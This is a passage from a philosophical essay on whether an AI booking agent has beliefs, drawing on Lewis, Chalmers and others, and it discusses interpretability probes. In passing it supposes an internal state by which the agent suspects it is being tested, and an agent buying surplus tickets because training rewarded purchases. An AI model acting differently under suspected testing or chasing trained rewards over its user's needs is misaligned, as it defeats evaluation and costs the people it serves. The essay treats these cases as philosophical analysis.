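Lewis's theory seems to favor the trained network as the relevant kind. As in the defective calculator example, a shared design can make a kind when it explains why the members have the same states, and every conversation on the network uses the same weights. Related networks have different weights, so the same pattern may mean something else in them. Different networks can play the same clerk, so the character explains why conversations sound alike but not why they would share inner states. If we judge the conversation only by itself, none of its states can be exceptional.

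Researchers already judge by the network. They train probes and text-producing tools on activations from many conversations, so such a tool would probably label T as suspicion. But if the company trained the network further and T lost its usual effects, it would be unclear whether to compare the agent with the original network or the new one. And anyone who rejects mad belief will say that T is not suspicion in this conversation, whatever it does in others.

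The choice of kind doesn't settle who has the belief. A single calculator has the number in its register, though we judge it by what other 58Cs do. In the same way, a single conversation could have beliefs even though we judge its states by the whole network. Chalmers argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to a conversation's thread of memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* illustrates the idea with an online shopping cart, which persists even though machines around the world help run it.

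Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that the character a user talks with in an AI conversation may have beliefs. The philosopher Jonathan Birch had called such characters an illusion, partly because a data center in Vancouver may process one step of a conversation and one in Virginia the next. Keeling and Street reply that a character arises in the exchange between a user and one or more models, as each side tries to predict the other, and so isn't inside any one model.

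They don't count every character as a mind. Suppose Roberta and Callum play a queen and a bard in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. We can predict the game by attributing beliefs to the queen and the bard, but the minds of the two players explain it more simply, so there are two minds instead of four. They reject the corresponding explanations of a conversation with a chatbot, on which the user is merely pretending or a model with a mind is playing a character without one. Their view suits a companion chatbot better than the booking agent, which may work for hours with no user present. Lewis would also ask which state plays the role of the character's beliefs. It might be the transcript together with whichever networks read it.

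### Whether human charity applies to it

Human charity may only partly suit a language model, even though the model learned from human writing and so might seem a better candidate for it than a Martian. Chalmers allows that AI psychology may be quite unlike ours, but expects anything with beliefs and desires to do, at least roughly, what it believes will get it what it wants. This principle is already part of fit, and it carries over to AI, as does the presumption in favor of natural contents, but our sense of what it is reasonable to expect and want may not.

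Suppose the agent buys Ms. Okafor three refundable tickets for different trains. If a human clerk did this, we would conclude that the clerk wasn't sure when the meeting was. The agent may be unsure too, or it may want to complete purchases because its training rewarded them. Under Lewis's improved version of Charity, we already consider what we would believe if we had Karl's history. For the agent, we must also consider what its training would lead it to want, and records of the training are better evidence of that than our own desires. We also can't presume that its opinions last, since according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals.

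### What each argument supports

Internal facts could help explain why the agent bought three tickets. If its activations showed that it represented the meeting time as uncertain, and changing that representation made it buy only one ticket, that would be good evidence that it was unsure. Friedman and Duede deny only that such evidence can replace tests of behavior in varied settings. But evidence for an interpretation need not be part of what makes it correct, just as a wedding ring is good evidence of marriage but doesn't make anyone married. So neither complete access to a model's internals nor the success of a particular tool shows that internal facts are part of what makes an interpretation correct.

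To show that, we need behavioral duplicates with different beliefs. Blockhead and Jones are one such pair, if Blockhead has no beliefs. If Lewis is right about kinds, the booking agent and an otherwise similar agent without T are another, because only one of them suspects a test. Lederman and Mahowald's interpretationist would have to attribute the same beliefs to both members of each pair, unless one member's mechanism better explained its behavior.

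An engineer who only wants to predict what the agent will do needs to know just its quasi-beliefs, since a suspicion that could never affect its behavior would never affect a booking. The difference between quasi-beliefs and beliefs matters more to someone who asks whether the agent is sincere. It also matters if the agent has desires and we could harm it by frustrating them, which is one of Goldstein and Levinstein's reasons for asking whether models have minds.

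None of these authors argues that internal facts are enough. Chalmers includes the system's surroundings because, on most theories, what a thought is about depends on them. Two identical copies of the booking agent could serve two different women called Ms. Okafor, and each copy would have beliefs about its own customer. Chalmers suggests that an interpreter who doesn't know the surroundings could identify the customer by a description, such as "the customer who sent this email".

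That would still leave other facts outside the agent. On Lewis's theory, T is suspicion partly because of what it does in other conversations. And a swapped interpretation, which gives the agent strange opinions and desires about horrors beyond the inbox, would fit the agent as well as one fits Karl. To reject it, we have to presume that the agent's opinions and desires are not so strange, and we can't get that presumption from its activations.
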